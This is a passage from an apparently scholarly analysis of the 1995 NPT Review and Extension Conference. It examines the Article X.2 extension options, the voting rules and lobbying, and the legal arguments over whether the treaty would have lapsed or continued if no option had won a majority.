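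Bunn's legal objection to the two-year extension also applied to such a plan, because the treaty does not authorise a second extension conference. If the 1995 conference had extended the treaty for one period of 25 years and asked the parties to meet again in 2020, a government that wanted to be free of the treaty could have argued that the second meeting had no power to renew it.

Supporters of a second conference could have answered that the word "periods" provided the authority. If the 1995 conference could approve a succession of periods, it could presumably decide how the parties would move from one to the next. Graham's periodic meetings to certify the treaty rest on a similar assumption. On this view, the parties in 2020 would have been carrying out the 1995 decision and needed no new power to extend the treaty.

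Bunn avoided the problem by arguing that, under automatic renewal, the 1995 conference would already have made the basic decision to extend the treaty. In his view, a later review conference could "call a halt" if the 1995 decision allowed it to, but it would not be an extension conference, because it would not be extending anything. The distinction is rather fine, since a vote to end the treaty would also decide its duration.

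Automatic renewal does, however, have a practical advantage. Suppose that in 2020 a government successfully argued that the later conference had no legal power. If the treaty needed that conference's approval to continue, the treaty would end. If it renewed automatically unless the conference stopped it, a vote to stop it would be void and the treaty would probably continue.

The vote would also have affected how much the doubt mattered. If every party had agreed in 2020 to continue, probably no one would have objected. After a close vote, the losing states would have had a reason to argue that the treaty had already expired, and the NPT did not name a court or other body to rule on that claim.

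### Extensions with conditions

Many governments cared more about what the nuclear powers would do in return for an extension than about its length. They might have preferred to extend the treaty on condition that those powers stopped testing or reduced their arsenals by a certain date.

Graham thought the conference could not add a new substantive condition. A body set up by a treaty has only the powers the treaty gives it, and this one could only choose among three durations. A new condition would change what the parties had agreed to when they joined, so it would have to go through the amendment procedure, where the states whose conduct it was meant to change could have blocked it.

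His argument applies most clearly to a condition that would end the treaty if the nuclear powers missed a target. Under that argument, a conference could still make recommendations that do not affect the treaty's duration. Mexico's draft, for example, combined indefinite extension with a list of recommended measures.

South Africa rejected binding conditions for a different reason. Goosen told Welsh that his government could not accept an extension with conditions that might end the treaty if the nuclear powers did not meet them. If the treaty had ended because a nuclear power failed to disarm, the states without nuclear weapons would have lost its protection against one another, while the nuclear power would have kept its weapons. Because the treaty was so hard to amend, South Africa wanted any new disarmament commitments to be politically rather than legally binding.

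A majority could also partly get around the limit on conditions. It could not make the treaty depend on a test ban, but it could choose a short extension that expired around the time it wanted the ban. Under a rolling extension, governments could vote to end the treaty for any reason, including slow progress on disarmament. The nuclear powers would have understood the threat even without a condition in the legal text. Bunn thought automatic renewal was a safer way to apply this pressure than a two-year extension, because the treaty would not end if the parties were still arguing at the deadline.

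According to Rauf and Johnson, Western governments presented every alternative to indefinite extension as full of pitfalls and ambiguities. They had a good case against a short extension and against any plan that relied on a second conference to keep the treaty in force. Their case against automatic renewal was weaker, because the main legal doubt was whether the parties could stop the renewals.

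## How the vote could have produced no majority

Under Article X.2, 90 parties had to vote for the same extension, so a state that abstained or stayed away counted against every option, including any it preferred. If 100 states had voted and 70 had chosen the same option, that option would still have failed. On procedural questions, by contrast, the conference counted only votes for and against, so abstentions and absences did not affect the result.

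In early 1994 Bunn thought such a failure was a serious risk. He expected the treaty to have 170 parties by the time of the conference, so an option would need 86 votes. Early surveys by Canada and the United States suggested that about 80 parties preferred indefinite extension, about six too few. Many parties had also skipped earlier conferences. Bunn assumed that 80 per cent would attend in 1995, a higher share than at any previous meeting. At that rate, only 64 of the 80 supporters would attend. He therefore called 120 supporters before the conference "a bare minimum". If 80 per cent of them came and voted yes, indefinite extension would get 96 votes, ten more than it needed.

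Attendance was much better than he had assumed. Of the 178 parties, 175 took part, so 90 votes was only slightly more than half of the states present. Dhanapala and Rydell attribute the turnout to the importance of the decision and to the move from Geneva to New York, which made it easier for developing countries with small missions to take part. North Korea, a sponsor of Indonesia's proposal, left before the decision, so the number fell to 174 and the proposal would have lost a vote.

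### The campaign for votes

The United States, Britain, France and Russia lobbied almost every government in the treaty to support indefinite extension. They also encouraged more states to join. This helped even though it raised the number of votes required, because every two new parties added only one vote to the threshold and could both vote yes.

Canada did much of the detailed work of winning support for indefinite extension. According to Rauf and Johnson, it concluded after the last preparatory session in January 1995 that the option still lacked a majority and was gaining support too slowly. It drew up a list of 74 governments to lobby in March and April, of which 27 were leaning towards indefinite extension, 28 were undecided and 19 were leaning against. They add that the nuclear powers' repeated approaches annoyed several governments that had already decided in favour for their own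 reasons.

The nuclear powers also made late concessions. Britain announced on 4 April that it would withdraw its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998, according to ACRONYM, a disarmament research group. Two days later, at the test ban talks in Geneva, Britain and France dropped their proposal to exempt safety tests from the ban.

The general debate, from 18 to 25 April, gave the first public measure of support. In the count that Dhanapala and Rydell cite, 35 states called for an indefinite and unconditional extension, and another 44 supported indefinite extension without calling it unconditional. The total of 79 was 11 short of a majority. Seven Arab states said their support depended on every state joining the treaty, above all Israel. Rauf and Johnson count the seven as opponents, which is probably better, since Israel was not about to join.

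Only 116 of the 175 parties at the conference spoke in the debate, and the other 59 had not declared a position there. Dhanapala, the conference president, consulted states that had not spoken or were still uncommitted and found a clear trend towards indefinite extension. Rauf and Johnson write that a majority for it was already evident in the first week.

### The meeting at Bandung

The Non-Aligned Movement was the only group large enough to stop indefinite extension. It had over 100 members at the conference, leaving fewer than 78 parties outside it, and 89 states acting together could have denied any proposal a majority. Thomas Graham, by then a senior member of the US delegation, later wrote, correctly, that no option could have won against coordinated opposition from the movement.

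Ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement met at Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, during the second week of the conference, but they could not agree on which extension to support or whether the vote should be secret. Indonesia, Iran and others wanted a rolling extension, but they did not settle on 25-year periods until Bandung. Egypt would not endorse any option without progress on Israel joining the treaty, and an Egyptian abstention would have counted against every proposal.

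Rauf and Johnson think the 25-year rolling extension might have attracted wider support if the Non-Aligned Movement's leaders had proposed it months earlier. Dhanapala also blames a lack of leadership. By the time the ministers met, many members had promised to support indefinite extension. Some Western governments might have taken a common non-aligned position into account, but the movement did not have one.

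### The three proposals

While the non-aligned ministers were trying to agree, Canada was collecting signatures for extending the treaty indefinitely. At a meeting in Geneva on 21 March, the Russian ambassador, Grigory Berdennikov, had suggested demonstrating support in some tangible way. Britain supplied a one-sentence text stating that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". Canada began collecting signatures on 19 April and aimed to have at least 90 by the deadline for proposals, 6 p.m. on 5 May.

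The proposal for indefinite extension had 65 signatures by 1 May and reached 90 on 4 May. Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland were among the states that waited to sign because they worried that an early majority would undercut negotiations on disarmament principles and stronger treaty reviews. The early counts therefore understated support for indefinite extension.

Three proposals met the deadline: Canada's one-sentence text, Indonesia's rolling extension, and Mexico's indefinite extension with recommendations attached. Mexico sought no co-sponsors. Indonesia's proposal had 11 sponsors at first, and Ghana, Tanzania and Zambia brought the total to 14. Canada's had 103 sponsors at first, including Canada itself, and eight more joined later, for a total of 111. The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Final Document* (1995) names them all. In the conference's *Verbatim Record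 of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Dhanapala describes the proposal as submitted by Canada "on behalf of 103 States Parties", which could be misread as Canada plus 103 others, giving a final total of 112.

Venezuela was among the eight latecomers, although it had earlier promoted a 25-year extension. No state sponsored more than one proposal, so the sponsors totalled 126 of the 178 parties. The other 52 included China, Egypt and South Africa. South Africa had already announced that it supported indefinite extension, so some states that had not sponsored Canada's proposal might still have voted for it.

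### The elimination ballot

Rule 28.3 of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Rules of Procedure* (1995) set out how the parties would decide on extending the treaty. If they had no consensus by Monday 8 May, the president would delay the vote for 48 hours to try to reach agreement. If that failed, voting would begin on Wednesday 10 May. Each state would vote for one proposal on a written ballot that listed them all. If no proposal received 90 votes, the one with the fewest would be dropped and the parties would vote again on the rest.

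Indonesia had originally suggested the eliminations. Non-aligned states had asked for the simultaneous vote because they feared that supporters of indefinite extension would force a quick vote on it before the conference had reviewed how well the nuclear powers had kept their promises. Putting every proposal on one ballot in the last week prevented that.

Eliminating the weakest proposal concentrates the votes on fewer options, but it does not guarantee that any of them will reach 90 votes. The invented figures below show how a proposal could come first in every round and still fall short. They assume that 174 states are present and four are absent.

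| Round (invented figures) | Canada's proposal | Indonesia's proposal | Mexico's proposal | Present but no valid vote | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74 | 42 | 38 | 20 | 4 |
| Second | 85 | 58 | Eliminated | 31 | 4 |
| Third | 88 | Eliminated | Eliminated | 86 | 4 |

In the second round, Canada's proposal wins 59 per cent of the votes cast but is five votes short of the required majority. In the third, it is the only proposal left and is still two votes short. The ballot papers had no box for voting against a proposal, so states that opposed the last remaining proposal could only abstain or spoil their papers, which would have had the same effect as voting against it.

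The risk of no majority depended much more on how many states abstained than on how close the contest was. If all 174 states present had voted for one of two proposals, the leading one would have missed the 90 votes needed for a majority only if it had received between 87 and 89. With 30 abstentions, it would have fallen short with anything from 72 to 89 votes.

The rules allowed some bargaining between rounds. Sponsors could revise or withdraw their proposal without anyone's permission at any time except during a ballot. Adding a new proposal was harder, because a majority of all the parties had to agree to consider it. That meant 90 votes, the same number needed to approve an extension. The easiest way to break a deadlock would have been for the sponsors of the leading proposal to revise it until enough of the abstainers accepted it.

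The rules did not cover the case where the last proposal left failed to win a majority. Read literally, they required the conference to eliminate the proposal with the fewest votes even if it was the only one remaining, which would have given the conference nothing to vote on. But they also required voting to continue until a proposal won a majority.

Opponents of a rolling extension could have tried to remove it from the ballot with a legal challenge before voting began. Under rule 26, if a party questioned whether the conference had the power to adopt a proposal, the conference had to settle that question before deciding on the proposal. If the opponents had succeeded, supporters of a rolling extension might have abstained instead of moving to another option.

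### The dispute over a secret ballot

The parties never agreed whether the ballot should be secret. Western and Eastern European governments wanted each state's vote to be public. The non-aligned states wanted secrecy to protect themselves from pressure by supporters of indefinite extension. Two preparatory sessions and a special meeting on 14 and 15 April failed to resolve the dispute, and talks continued throughout the conference.

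The 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference attached two model voting procedures to its rules. Under the first, each ballot paper would carry the state's name, and the secretariat would circulate a list of how each state had voted. Under the second, the papers would have no names and the secretariat would report only the totals. The conference was to choose between them by a majority of the states voting on the question, so abstentions would not have counted against either method. It adopted the rules on 10 May, the day voting was supposed to begin, but had not yet made this choice.

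Canada's list gave supporters of indefinite extension some of the benefits of a public vote, because 111 governments had put their support in writing. But a signature did not oblige a government to vote the same way, and a secret ballot would have let it change its mind without anyone knowing. Some states that were ready to support indefinite extension also wanted a secret ballot. Dhanapala and Rydell see this demand as an assertion of independence and a sign that support was somewhat fragile.

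Two opponents of indefinite extension thought that states would have voted differently in secret or without pressure. After the decision on 11 May, Malaysia's delegate said that his country would have preferred a secret ballot and believed "the outcome would have been different". Nigeria's delegate thought that in "a free and fair vote" several other states would have favoured the 25-year rolling extension. Iran's delegate told the conference that the nuclear powers and their allies had sought support "by any means possible", and that states had often attached reservations or conditions to their support.

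These statements are good evidence of resentment but weaker evidence that the result would have changed. All three countries had sponsored the losing proposal, and none named a government that would have switched. At least 22 of the 111 sponsors of Canada's proposal would have had to abandon it for its support to fall below 90 votes, and more if South Africa or other non-sponsors had voted for it. A secret ballot could have produced that many defections, but "several" defections would not have been enough.

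### How likely a failure was

The risk that no option would win a majority was greatest before the conference. In early 1994 indefinite extension had about 80 supporters, and nobody could know how many would attend. If the non-aligned states had united behind another option that year, both sides might have fallen short of a majority. Even in late April 1995, a vote right after the general debate would have been risky, because only 79 states had publicly supported indefinite extension.

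By 5 May, failure was unlikely. Canada had 103 signatures for indefinite extension, and almost all the parties were in New York. The governments managing its list checked whether the sponsors' credentials were in order in case they had to vote. They also called the sponsors together at short notice on 10 May and the morning of 11 May. According to Rauf and Johnson, over 90 delegations came each time, enough to extend the treaty indefinitely if they all voted as they had signed.

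Dhanapala was less confident about a vote on all three proposals. He thought it would have been difficult and confusing, and the result "not a foregone conclusion", because many sponsors of Canada's proposal also found Mexico's attractive. His doubt was mainly about which proposal would win. The Canadian and Mexican proposals would both have extended the treaty indefinitely, so if they had split the vote in the first round, their supporters could have united behind one once the other was eliminated. For the conference to fail, many of those supporters would have had to abstain because they had lost their preferred text.

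Supporters of indefinite extension were more likely to win narrowly than to fall short of a majority, but they had reasons to avoid a narrow victory too. ACRONYM notes that even Western governments that considered a majority sufficient wanted the largest one they could get, to give the permanent treaty more authority. Dhanapala, like Bunn, worried about a divisive vote, and he spent the last week looking for a text that the parties could adopt without one.

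### Keeping the conference open

If the vote had produced no majority, the conference would have had to stay open. Rule 28.3 allowed it to close "only when the decision required" by Article X.2 had been reached, though the rule could not make 90 governments agree. American negotiators had already assumed in 1967 that the conference could not end without a decision.

The conference was due to end on Friday 12 May, which left less than three days for all the rounds of voting and any bargaining between them. A recess would have been the obvious way to gain time. In 1994, Bunn thought that without agreement on at least the scope and duration of a test ban, there might not be enough votes to do anything except recess the conference while the test ban negotiations continued.

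Stopping the voting would have been much easier than completing it. Under rule 20, any delegate could move to suspend or adjourn a meeting, and the conference had to vote on the motion at once, without debate. The motion needed only a majority of those voting. If 110 states had voted, 56 could have stopped the meeting, while deciding the treaty's future required 90 votes.

But Rule 20 refers to a "meeting", which usually means a single session. Opponents could have argued that a recess of several months was a matter of substance and so needed more than a procedural majority. The president would have ruled on this, and his ruling would have stood unless a majority of those voting overturned it.

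Some states that wanted a test ban had proposed extending the treaty by two years. A long recess would also have kept up the pressure on the nuclear powers, without setting an end date for the treaty or requiring a second extension conference. But the treaty's first 25 years had ended on 5 March, and a recess would have left undecided whether it was to continue.

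## The legal arguments for lapse and for continuation

If the conference had gone into a long recess, or closed without 90 votes for any option, every government would have had to work out whether it was still bound by the treaty. Graham had published the fullest argument that governments would still be bound. In 1989 he knew of no author who directly disagreed, so the case for lapse rests mainly on the wording of Article X.2 and on passing remarks by officials and scholars.

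### Graham's case for continuation

Graham began with the three extension options in Article X.2, each of which would leave the treaty in force the day after the vote. He concluded that the conference could decide how long to extend the treaty but could not end it. He called the clause "a challenge to the parties" to agree on how much longer the treaty would last. Nothing in the clause provided for the treaty to end if they failed to agree.

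If the treaty lapsed without a decision, there would be an odd result that Graham did not spell out. 89 of the 178 parties could have ended the treaty by abstaining, yet a vote by 177 of them to end it would have had no legal effect, because Article X.2 does not offer termination and the general law of treaties requires every party's consent. It is hard to see why the drafters would have given this power to half the parties if they abstained but denied it to an almost unanimous conference. The contrast is weaker because a majority could have come close to immediate termination by choosing a very short extension, but that would still have taken 90 votes.

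Graham also relied on the negotiations, in which, he said, no country had ever argued that the treaty would end after 25 years. He thought that if the treaty had been designed to end unless the parties acted, they might have had to face all the political difficulties of the original negotiation again. He also shared the American negotiators' fear that states would prepare for an end date. In his account, the compromise of January 1968 assured supporters of a permanent treaty that it would last at least a generation and would not be about to end when the 25 years were up, while the other side got a conference that could set a limit later.

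He therefore concluded that the treaty would stay in force "until the parties agree otherwise by majority vote", even if states boycotted the conference, the conference never met, or it met and could not agree. On this view, a deadlock would not have made the treaty permanent, because ninety states could have returned two years later and limited it to another decade.

Some of Graham's own wording weakens his case. He called the first 25 years the treaty's "initially authorized period" and wrote that it had entered into force "for a twenty-five year period". These descriptions leave open what would have authorised the treaty to continue into a 26th year. He also wrote that the negotiating record and the US Senate hearings "clearly indicate" an intention that the treaty should last indefinitely. The two superpowers certainly wanted that, but they removed the words "unlimited duration" from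 their draft because other governments objected. An interpreter would therefore need a good reason to treat unlimited duration as implied.

Graham's article did not commit the US government. Speaking for the United States at the last preparatory session, in January 1995, he called indefinite extension "an absolute requirement" for a stable strategic environment. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 3rd Meeting (Closed)* (1995) does not show him mentioning that the treaty might survive without a decision. He may have left this out for tactical reasons, since undecided governments would have felt less pressure to vote for an extension if they thought the treaty was safe anyway.

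### The case for lapse

The wording of the clause offers some support for lapse. To extend something usually means to continue it past the point where it would otherwise end. An "additional" period has to follow an earlier one, and the only earlier period in Article X.2 is the 25 years before the conference. On this reading, the drafters set a term by implication.

A defender of Graham could answer that "extended" means only that the treaty is guaranteed to stay in force for a further period, counted from the conference. That reading is possible, but it is not the first one most readers would see. However, diplomats did not always distinguish between the clause's two verbs, "continue" and "extend". The 1995 decision (United Nations, 1995) refers in one sentence to a majority for "indefinite extension" and to a treaty that "shall continue in force indefinitely".

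The voting rule provides a better argument for lapse. Article X.2 requires a majority of all the parties for indefinite extension, just as it does for a fixed period. Suppose 60 of the 178 parties wanted a permanent treaty and the other 118 were split between several shorter terms. If the treaty continued by default, the 60 would get their permanent treaty without winning the vote, as long as the others stayed divided. The majority requirement would then restrict only the states that wanted a limit. It would also mean that the governments that had objected to "unlimited duration" accepted a clause in 1968 that gave them exactly that unless they could later assemble a majority against it.

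The *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994), by the Office of the Chief State Law Adviser, used similar reasoning on a different question. It argued that the drafters must have intended three options with different effects, and so rejected any interpretation that made two of them the same. By that logic, a conference that chose nothing should not produce the same result as one that chose indefinite extension.

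The South African lawyers' account of the drafting also helps the case for lapse. They wrote that the negotiators had taken Italy's proposal for a renewable term, deleted the automatic renewal, and added a conference to decide "at the end of the first term" whether to prolong the treaty. The deletion seems to imply that the treaty needed a decision to survive, but only if the 25 years were a term. Italy had needed automatic renewal because its text set a term of X years, and the negotiators removed that term as well. Without a term, there was nothing to renew, so deleting the renewal would not show that the treaty could lapse.

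The timing of the conference is the most serious problem for the lapse reading. Article X.2 requires the parties to meet 25 years after the treaty's entry into force, not earlier. If the treaty had expired on 5 March 1995, there would have been no treaty to extend and no parties to vote when the conference opened on 17 April. According to Graham, the conference could have met as late as March 1996. Drafters who wanted a 25-year term with an option to renew would have scheduled the decision before the term ended. Italy's amendment did this by requiring a state that wished to leave to give notice six months before the term ended.

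A supporter of lapse could reply that the treaty would last until the conference had a chance to decide, and would end if the conference closed without a decision. This version is coherent, but it makes the term 25 years plus an unspecified time, ending with an event that the clause does not mention. If the conference never met, the treaty would have no identifiable end date.

### Who spoke of expiry, and what they meant

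Most people who spoke of the treaty expiring were not making a legal argument. In his 1988 speech, Rajiv Gandhi used the 1995 date to introduce a replacement treaty that would bind the nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons by 2010. Nigeria's representative spoke of extending the treaty's life "when it expires in 1995", although an expired treaty could no longer be extended. Both may have meant only that the treaty's guaranteed period would end that year and its future would come up for decision. Graham thought some developing countries were using the duration issue to press the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals.

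Georges Fischer, a French jurist whose book on the treaty appeared in English in 1971, argued more carefully that a majority could end the treaty after 25 years. Graham quotes him as writing that the preparatory work showed this "in spite of the ambiguity of the text". Shaker, who had presided over the 1985 review conference, cautiously disagreed. He thought the conference was "apparently not juridically entitled to terminate" the treaty. Graham tried to reconcile Fischer's statement with his own view by suggesting that a majority could end the treaty at some later date. This is a little strained, since Fischer seems to have meant the 25-year point itself.

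Even so, Fischer's view does not support lapse by deadlock. If ending the treaty takes a majority, a conference with no majority for anything cannot end it. For the same reason, Sutter's law journal note, *The Nonproliferation Treaty and the "New World Order"* (1993), does not support it either. In the abstract, the treaty faces "either extinction or extension", and Sutter writes that the parties may by majority vote "simply terminate it". He cites only the treaty for this, although Article X.2 contains no such option. He reports Graham's contrary view in a footnote but does not answer it.

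Specialists could be just as imprecise. About 30 of them met in February 1993 at a workshop organised by Harvard University and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Preparation for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Extension Conference in 1995*, Chrzanowski's (1993) summary of the workshop, warns of what might follow if the parties "decide on no extension". This wording implies that the conference could choose to end the treaty, but that choice is not among the four options the summary lists. Chrzanowski expected lawyers to argue about whether the parties could hold a second extension vote after a fixed period, but did not discuss what would happen if the first vote produced no majority.

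At the preparatory session of January 1995, two delegates came closer to a legal claim. According to the United Nations record, Indonesia's representative referred to the treaty's provisions "stipulating that it was to remain in force for 25 years". Article X.2 contains no such stipulation. Iran's representative recalled "a unanimous call for a limited original life-span". The call was not unanimous, since both superpowers had wanted unlimited duration and Egypt and Canada had supported them.

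Loose descriptions of the treaty's term continued even after the conference. In a newspaper article, *The South African concept on nukes*, Minty (1995) wrote that the NPT had been adopted "for a fixed period of 35 years" and was "due for renewal". Abdul Minty was an adviser to South Africa's foreign minister and had worked on the conference negotiations, and his government had circulated a legal opinion on the clause. Since even he got the number of years wrong, a casual reference to expiry by someone further from the negotiations is poor evidence of a considered legal view.

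Governments that did prepare carefully for the 1995 conference concentrated on the options they might choose. *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (du Preez, 2026) reproduces the chart that Peter Goosen showed to South Africa's deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, at the start of April 1995. The chart sets out five kinds of extension, with the likely supporters and consequences of each, but does not include the possibility that the conference would choose none of them. The South African legal opinion also does not discuss what would happen if the parties could not agree on any extension in 1995.

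### The middle reading

A middle reading is that the treaty would have stayed in force after a deadlock, but the parties would still have been obliged to decide on its duration. *Issues at the 1995 NPT Conference* (1994), a report from the Programme for Promoting Nuclear Non-Proliferation (PPNN), comes closest to stating this reading. PPNN briefed diplomats before the conference, and its director, John Simpson, wrote the report after a seminar in October 1994.

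Simpson discussed draft rules that would have allowed a recess only after at least one option had failed to win a majority. He wrote that the treaty "would remain in full effect for all parties" during the recess, but that the recess would have to be finite and fairly short, because a long one would amount to an indefinite or long extension. Without that limit, the parties could extend the treaty by 20 years by leaving the conference open that long, without the 90 votes needed for a majority.

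He did not explain what would happen if a recess lasted too long. The treaty might then lapse, or it might stay in force while the parties remained in breach of their duty to decide. Only the second answer is fully consistent with the middle reading.

Simpson also mentioned a proposal to postpone the decision until the nuclear powers had concluded specific disarmament agreements. He thought this probably went beyond a narrow interpretation of Article X.2. Some people believed postponement would be legal if a majority of the parties accepted it, but others disagreed. On the first view, a long recess would have needed 90 votes, not just the simple majority required to adjourn a meeting.

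Others accepted parts of the middle reading. Bunn did not suggest that a recess for test ban talks would end the treaty, and his list of forms of "group withdrawal" did not include a deadlock. This does not fit easily with his warning that the treaty's bargain would be lost without an extension.

Ecuador's delegate told the January 1995 session that the conference "could not conclude without taking a decision". He said that neither the treaty nor the rules of procedure envisaged its ending without one, and that this would have grave consequences for all mankind. His claim that the conference had to decide fits the middle reading, but his warning about the consequences suggests he was not confident the treaty would survive.

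The middle reading rests on the word "shall". Under Article X.2, a conference "shall be convened to decide", and the decision "shall be taken" by a majority. A state that fails to carry out a treaty duty is normally in breach but remains bound. Under the Vienna Convention, even a material breach by one party does not automatically end a multilateral treaty, and the other parties can end it on that ground only if they all agree. It would be surprising if a failure to agree on the treaty's duration had a more drastic effect than a serious violation of its main obligations.

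The middle reading also answers the best argument for lapse, that continuation by default would make a vote for indefinite extension pointless. After a deadlock, a later majority could still limit the treaty, whereas 90 votes for indefinite extension would have made the treaty permanent by removing that power. As the South African Office of the Chief State Law Adviser pointed out, the treaty could then end only if all the parties withdrew or agreed to terminate it. The same answer works for Graham's version of continuation, because he also thought a majority could act later.

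In practice, the difference might have been small. The depositary governments would probably have had to reconvene the conference, and all three wanted indefinite extension. If they had done nothing, the treaty would have continued with no end date. A majority of the parties could have asked for another review conference after five years, but opponents could have questioned that conference's power to decide the treaty's duration. Supporters could have replied that it was finishing the work of 1995 and was not a second extension conference.

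The table compares the readings. Its version of the lapse reading is the one in which the treaty remains in force until the conference has had a chance to decide.

| Situation | Lapse | Continuation | Middle reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conference never meets | Treaty ends, but on no clear date | In force | In force, and the parties must still hold the conference |
| The conference recesses | In force until it closes | In force | In force, but the recess must be short |
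| The conference closes without a decision | Treaty ends | In force | In force, and the parties must try again |
| A majority later agrees on a fixed period | Too late | Valid, on Graham's view | Valid |

### Applying the Vienna Convention

On ordinary meaning, the Convention's first test, the treaty's wording offers support for both lapse and continuation, but one argument for lapse depends on an incomplete quotation. The South African Office of the Chief State Law Adviser noted that the parties were to "decide whether the Treaty shall continue in force", and described this as "a positive decision". Quoted alone, this suggests that the parties had to answer yes or no. The full clause continues with "indefinitely, or shall be extended", so they were choosing between two ways of keeping the treaty in force. The Office was discussing votes between later fixed periods and did not apply the phrase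 to a deadlock in 1995.

The other authentic languages leave the ambiguity in place. The French text asks whether the treaty "demeurera en vigueur" (will remain in force) indefinitely or "sera prorogé" (will be extended) for one or more further periods. French lawyers typically use "proroger" for lengthening a period that would otherwise run out, so the French supports lapse slightly more than the English does. The Spanish text uses the equivalent verb, "prorrogar", and the Russian text uses a verb meaning "to prolong". But all three use these verbs only for the option of fixed periods. Under the other option, the treaty remains or continues in force, as in the English, and none of the texts contains a sentence ending it after 25 years. Since the texts do not conflict on this point, the Convention's rule for reconciling different languages does not help.

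The context includes the withdrawal clause in the same article. Graham reasonably argued that the clause met some of the concerns of states that feared a permanent commitment, because they could leave in an emergency and did not need the whole treaty to end. But he acknowledged that the clause had been in the drafts throughout the dispute and so was not part of the compromise over duration. Italy and West Germany had wanted more than emergency withdrawal.

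Graham also noted that the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty have no explicit duration clauses, and that governments assume both last indefinitely. This supports the view that a treaty without a stated term does not expire. It is less helpful for the NPT, which has a duration clause because its negotiators could not agree on unlimited duration.

The treaty's object and purpose favour continuation. A treaty meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons would have served that purpose badly if it had ended because its members could not choose between 25 more years and an indefinite term. The South African lawyers also thought that an ambiguous provision should be read in the way that makes the treaty most effective. But almost any treaty would achieve more if it lasted longer, and an interpreter who relied on purpose alone could ignore real expiry dates. The same lawyers warned against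 amending a treaty under the guise of interpreting it.

The parties' practice before the conference does not settle the question either. They had made conflicting statements about expiry, so they had no common interpretation that could count under the Convention. Representatives of 175 states met as parties to the treaty six weeks after its 25th anniversary, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed end date of 5 March 1995. Their attendance is still consistent with the view that the treaty would have lapsed when the conference closed without a decision.

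The strongest argument for continuation rests on the Convention's rules on termination, under which supporters of lapse must show that Article X.2 itself ends the treaty. They can only infer this from words such as "additional" and "extended". A treaty can set a term by implication, but this inference must also supply an end date, and the date those words suggest had passed before the conference began.

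### Egypt's condition

Graham's best public evidence from the negotiating record is Egypt's condition, set in February 1968, that the paragraph must not make it possible to end the treaty after 25 years. He took this to mean that Egypt was not agreeing to a treaty that would end then.

That is a fair account of what Egypt wanted, but its delegate put it as a condition. He would have had little reason to ask for this if he had been sure the text ruled out termination. The joint draft had been before the committee for a month, and he evidently thought somebody might read termination into it. His statement also suggests that the wording was open to doubt from the start.

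Egypt's condition also requires more than the clause does. Graham accepted that a one-week extension was technically possible, so even on his reading the article did not meet the condition. The statement therefore cannot be a precise guide to what the article means.

Graham observes that no negotiating country argued for the treaty to end after 25 years, but he does not quote any delegate saying publicly that it would survive a deadlock. The American delegation took that position in a secret telegram in December 1967, but other governments could not have agreed to an interpretation they had never seen.

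### Which reading is stronger

The argument for continuation is more convincing than the argument for lapse, and the middle reading is its most convincing form. Article X.2 contains no sentence that ends the treaty, and it schedules the decision for after a 25-year term would have expired. The middle reading also gives the majority vote a purpose. Graham's argument does too, but only because he allowed a later majority to limit the treaty. If he had claimed that a deadlock would make the treaty permanent, the voting rule would have been a serious objection.

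The words "extended" and "additional" still support the lapse reading, as does the removal of "unlimited duration" from the draft. A competent lawyer could have defended that reading without misreading the text. Fischer called the text ambiguous soon after it was written, and the main scholarly defence of continuation came from an official of a government that wanted the treaty to last.

The doubt would also have depended on how the conference failed. During a short recess, the treaty would have remained in force on all three readings, except under a strict version of lapse that the conference's own timing makes implausible. If the conference had formally closed without a decision, a supporter of lapse could have pointed to a definite moment when the treaty ended. Most governments would have had good legal grounds to reject that claim. But a government that wanted to leave the treaty would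 have had an arguable case that it no longer applied, without having to invoke the withdrawal clause or give three months' notice.

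## Who could have settled the dispute and what depended on it

The NPT has no disputes clause, so if the conference had failed and governments had disagreed about whether the treaty was still in force, they would have had no obvious forum for resolving the disagreement. Nigeria tried to have the meaning of Article X.2 examined before the conference met.

### Nigeria's request for legal interpretations

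In September 1994, at the third preparatory session in Geneva, some delegations proposed that the UN Secretariat write a background paper on the legal interpretation of Article X.2. Others disagreed, and the 89 states present postponed the matter until the next session, in January 1995, according to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Progress Report of the Preparatory Committee for the 1995 Conference* (1994). The report does not name the delegations, but Britain's ambassador later said that Nigeria had made the proposal. A Secretariat paper would not have bound anyone, but the Secretariat had no vote on the extension, unlike the governments whose lawyers wrote about it.

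Without waiting for January, Nigeria introduced a draft resolution on 7 November in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Indonesia, Mexico, Namibia, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe co-sponsored it. The draft no longer asked the Secretariat for an opinion but invited the parties to send in their own interpretations, which the Secretary-General would compile as a background document for the conference.

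The debate on 17 November, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 22nd Meeting* (1994), was mostly about whether the Assembly should be involved at all. Sir Michael Weston, the British ambassador, said on behalf of all three depositary governments that legal interpretation of the treaty was "a matter solely for the States parties", and that Nigeria was trying to bypass the preparatory sessions. Germany made the same objection for the European Union. Nigeria's delegate answered that the interpretations were needed to correct a "prevailing tendentious interpretation". He did not say which interpretation he meant, but it was probably the Western argument that every alternative to indefinite extension was legally risky.

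Weston's objection to the forum had some merit. India, Israel and Pakistan could vote on the resolution without having joined the treaty, while Switzerland, a party to the treaty, could not because it was not yet a member of the UN. But governments had already deferred the question once at the preparatory sessions, and any that preferred to leave it unanswered could hope for another deferral there.

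The depositaries had also offered amendments, including one making clear that the treaty could be extended only in the ways listed in Article X.2. The sponsors rejected the amendments, and the committee approved the draft by 77 votes to 39, with 32 abstentions. China and South Africa voted in favour, and Egypt abstained.

On 15 December the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 49/75 F, by 103 votes to 40 with 25 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *General and complete disarmament*, 1994). In the preamble, the Assembly acknowledged that governments had expressed "various interpretations" of Article X.2, but it did not describe them. It invited governments to give their views on the "options and actions available". They could have used that invitation to address what would happen if the conference failed to decide, but the Assembly did not specifically ask them to.

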